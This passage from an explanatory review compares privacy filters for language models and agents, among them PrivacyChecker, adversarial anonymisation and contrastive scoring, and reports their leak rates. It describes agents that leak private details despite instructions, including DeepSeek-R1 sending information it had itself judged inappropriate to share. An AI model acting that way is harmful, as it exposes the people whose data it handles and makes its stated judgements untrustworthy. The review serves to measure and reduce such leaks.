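With only 53 interviews, a difference of a few identifications could be due to chance. The interviews were also unusually easy to trace, so the table is better for comparing methods than for estimating how many people a release would expose. AURA gives no formal guarantee, and a stronger attacker might find clues that these three missed.

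### Checking the flow

An AI agent that manages someone's email already has their private information, so a filter has to control what the agent shares. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can recognize private information and still leak it. When asked whether certain information was sensitive, the model answered yes 98 percent of the time, but it leaked such information in 33 percent of tasks, despite instructions in its prompt to be discreet. Its written reasoning was mostly about completing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

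PrivacyChecker, the proposed remedy, is a set of instructions added to the agent's prompt. The agent first lists every flow of information the task would involve, describing each by the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then judges whether each flow is appropriate, gives a reason, and writes its message using only the flows it approved. A company can add its own rules, such as never sharing phone numbers.

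On 493 tasks from the PrivacyLens benchmark, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1 to 8.3 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1 to 7.3 percent. Helpfulness fell slightly for all eight models the researchers tested, although they say it did not make the agents less helpful. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 tasks. In 18 of them it had wrongly approved the flow, and in 11 it had correctly rejected the flow but included the information anyway. It had overlooked the flow in only three, and the other four were scoring errors. A program outside the model could prevent leaks of rejected information by comparing the finished message with the list of rejected flows.

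PrivacyChecker was less effective on more complicated tasks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 worked with live tools such as Gmail. PrivacyChecker reduced the leak rate from 24.3 to 6.7 percent when a task needed two tools, but only from 28.6 to 16.7 percent when it needed three.

Microsoft also tried to build this judgement into the model itself. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues first prompted models to reason about which details a task needed, then trained them with rewards for completing tasks without improper disclosures. According to Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), the training used only about 700 synthetic examples. Training reduced leaks by about a third in three of the four models in Microsoft's table, but Llama 3.1 8B leaked about as often as before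 (18.5 percent, compared with 18.2). The reasoning prompt alone made Mistral 7B much less helpful, but training restored its helpfulness score.

Such training may not carry over to harder settings. On CIMemories, the benchmark in which an assistant remembers more and more about a user, *It Takes Two* reports that a model trained with Microsoft's method had leaked about 21 percent of attributes after 48 tasks, compared with 26 percent for the untrained model. Later training can also undo the benefit. *Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application, where it doesn't belong.

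Applying a flow rule also requires knowing who is involved. PrivacyChecker should block Text B if the prompt shows that the sender works at a clinic and the recipient is the patient's employer, but it may have too little information to judge if the prompt gives only two email addresses. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) identify unclear context as a crucial barrier to good judgements by models in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*. A company can often supply the missing roles from its staff directory or customer records.

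### Scoring a filter by what remains

Precision and recall are poor measures of these filters. Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment whose author mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. A filter that masks one of these two clues has a recall of about 50 percent, but the reader still learns the author's age. A more accurate test is to attack the filtered text and record what the attacker learns.

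The attacker should preferably be a different model from the one inside the filter, since a filter can become good at defeating one model in particular. Li and colleagues did this in most of their tests. The score must also include usefulness, because a filter can prevent every leak by returning a blank page. Wang and colleagues therefore report a second leak rate that counts only the tasks in which the agent was helpful. On this measure, the rate for GPT-4o with PrivacyChecker rises from 8.3 to 9.2 percent.

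Asking a language model whether a text is private is less reliable than it sounds. In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a photograph of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and the politician John Kerry with identifying features obscured. They asked whether anything in it could identify DiCaprio, and the model said yes. When they asked whether the identification was conclusive, it said no, citing much the same clues. When they asked who the people were, it named two other men.

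Their alternative compares documents with one another. Take a filtered document and a second document that mentions the same person, in both its original and filtered versions. If the first document is more similar to the original version than to the filtered one, it probably still contains something of what the filter was meant to remove. In symbols, let F be the filter, x the document under test, y the second document and D a measure of how far apart two texts are in meaning. The violation is

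v(x, y) = max{0, D(F(x), F(y)) − D(F(x), y)}

For example, if the filtered x is 0.55 from the filtered y but only 0.40 from the original y, the violation is 0.15. The filter's score is the largest violation over all pairs, and 0 is the best result. Computing the score doesn't require listing in advance every clue that might identify the person.

The researchers applied this to 1,841 Enron emails that mention Ken Lay, the company's chairman, with each detector on its most inclusive standard setting.

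| Detector | Largest violation | Emails still containing "Ken Lay" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.305 | 225 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.195 | 9 |
| Presidio | 0.191 | 17 |
| Google Cloud DLP | 0.143 | 0 |

Google's tool removed the name everywhere, but the test still found an email saying that its recipient had sold "$101 million worth of Enron stock" while urging employees to buy. A search for his name would have missed that email. OpenAI's filter is supposed to leave the names of public figures alone, so its result may be partly intentional.

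The test assumes that the second documents represent the clues that matter and that the measure of meaning connects those clues with the person. The measure can fail for someone absent from its training data. In an experiment with images of an invented child, the standard model detected no violation after the researchers hid the child's head and skin. A version trained on the child's pictures still detected one until they also hid the clothing. The measure can fail even for a famous person. One set of DiCaprio photographs received a perfect score although his name was legible on a wall behind him.

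The score also depends entirely on the worst pair, so it suits a release where one failure is serious, but it reveals little about the typical document. It measures only what a text still reveals about someone, so a message gets the same score whether it goes to the pilot's doctor or her employer.

### Comparing the costs

These studies' headline figures aren't comparable because they measure different things. CAPID reports accuracy on single details, Privasis the share of whole records that pass, adversarial anonymisation the share of facts an attacker can infer, and PrivacyChecker the share of agent tasks with a leak. Li and colleagues' table compares several methods on the same texts, but it doesn't include CAPID, Privasis or PrivacyChecker. The methods' practical drawbacks are easier to compare.

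| Filter | What processes the unmasked text | Amount of computation | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier detector | a local program | very little | marked spans and types |
| CAPID | a local model | one model response | spans, types and relevance labels |
| Privasis | a local model | one rewrite | the rewritten text |
| Adversarial anonymisation | GPT-4 or a local model | two responses per round | the attacker's guesses |
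| AURA | a model with web search, then an editing model | many responses | the blanks and their replacements |
| PrivacyChecker | the agent's own model | a longer response | a judgement on each flow |

The strongest filters need a capable model, but sending private text to an outside provider for cleaning defeats much of the purpose. Local models reduce this problem. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, came close to GPT-4 at adversarial anonymisation. AURA's best versions are harder to run privately because they begin by searching the web for clues from the raw interview, and the search terms may reveal private details. PrivacyChecker doesn't hide anything from the agent's provider, since its purpose is to control what the agent sends to others.

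Cost matters most for large collections. Adversarial anonymisation with GPT-4 cost up to 3.5 cents per comment per round, so three rounds on a million comments could cost up to $105,000. Downloadable models are cheaper, and in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) trained lighter models to do similar work in real time. For most training data, pattern matching will probably remain the only affordable option.

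Rewriting is also harder to audit than masking, because a masked word is obvious but a fluent replacement may change the meaning without the reader noticing. When people compared 122 of AURA's rewritten passages with the originals, they judged 87 percent to be faithful. Staab and colleagues accept that traditional masking may suit legal documents and patient records better, because a reader can be sure that the filter only removed text. PrivacyChecker's reasons are useful to an auditor, but DeepSeek-R1 sometimes ignored its own judgements, so an auditor also has to check what the model sent.

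A conventional detector normally marks the same spans every time it processes the same text, but a language model's output often varies between runs. In the CIMemories results that Schneier quotes, GPT-5 had improperly revealed 9.6 percent of attributes after 40 tasks when each prompt ran once, and 25.1 percent when each ran five times, because it revealed different details each time. A company that tests a language model filter only once can therefore badly underestimate what it will leak in regular use.

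### Four approaches to private prompts

Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single tool can make prompts private in every setting. They judge each tool by five properties: how strong its protection is, how good the model's answers are, how much computing it needs, how well it adapts to different fields, and how easy it is to use. They then compare four broad approaches.

| Approach | What it does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
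|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | removes, masks or generalises parts of the prompt | cheap and easy to use | no guarantee, and it misses context |
| Differential privacy | changes the prompt at random, so that many similar prompts could have produced it | a mathematical limit on leakage | worse answers |
| Cryptography | lets the model compute on encrypted text, or splits the text among several servers | hides the prompt without changing it | far too slow for large models |
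| Contextual integrity | checks whether sharing the information suits the setting | adapts to the situation | norms are hard to specify |

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee, but it can still leave a secret exposed. For example, if it replaces the name of a medicine with that of a similar one, the provider may still work out the user's illness. Cryptography avoids this but takes a lot of computation, because the standard methods are fairly efficient for multiplication but inefficient for other operations that language models use at every layer.

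Ganesh and colleagues illustrate the choice with three invented users. Tao wants help with casual emails and needs speed more than strong protection, so sanitisation is enough. Sasha handles confidential company documents and can't accept worse answers, so cryptography is the closest fit despite the extra computation it needs. Avery wants a marathon training plan without being targeted by advertisers and will check the advice, so differential privacy might work.

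The researchers also reviewed 31 papers and 11 publicly available tools. More than three quarters of the papers proposed methods for every use of language models, and more than half didn't discuss how their method might fail. All 11 tools were for general chatbot use, and none relied on differential privacy, although much of the research does.

Ganesh and colleagues accept that a basic filter can be useful, but warn that people may share more if they wrongly believe it protects them. They also argue, less convincingly, that no future tool can be both easy to use and adaptable to every field, because adapting it requires users to understand privacy. CAPID still makes many mistakes, but it adapts to each question without asking the user to configure anything. Their evidence supports testing filters separately for each use better than it supports the claim that a general tool is impossible.

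### Combining detectors with contextual judgement

Detectors and contextual models fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. A detector finds card numbers and email addresses consistently and with little compute. Contextual models are better at judging illnesses, jobs and stories, but they sometimes fail to remove names or share information they have just classified as private.

In a layered design, a local detector set for high recall runs first. It removes passwords, access tokens, card numbers and government ID numbers, and no later model can restore them unless the company has approved that particular use. Numbered labels replace contact details, which the company's own software can restore. A contextual filter then handles everything else, using the recipient and purpose that the software supplies. The detector runs again on the output to catch anything the model has added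 or failed to remove.

With Text A, the detector would replace Nora Lindqvist's name, address and phone number with labels. The contextual filter would approve a delivery message to a courier, and the shop's software would restore the real details before sending it. With Text B, the detector might mask only the island and the month. The contextual filter would have to recognise that a clinic was sending news of a patient's treatment to her employer, and stop the message.

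The second layer should depend on the job. CAPID suits a person asking a chatbot for advice, and PrivacyChecker suits an agent that writes to other people. A flow rule is of little use for a published dataset, which has no particular recipient. It would be better to rewrite the text to resist an attacker with web search.

If a detector misses 2 percent of names and a second filter independently misses 20 percent, together they miss 0.4 percent. But the errors may not be independent, because an unusual surname that confuses one model can easily confuse the other. False alarms also add up, as they did when Maier and colleagues combined thirteen detectors. A high-recall setting therefore best suits credentials and contact details, which the software can leave out or restore. None of these studies tested the whole combination, so a company would need to measure leaks and lost content on its own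 documents, over repeated runs.
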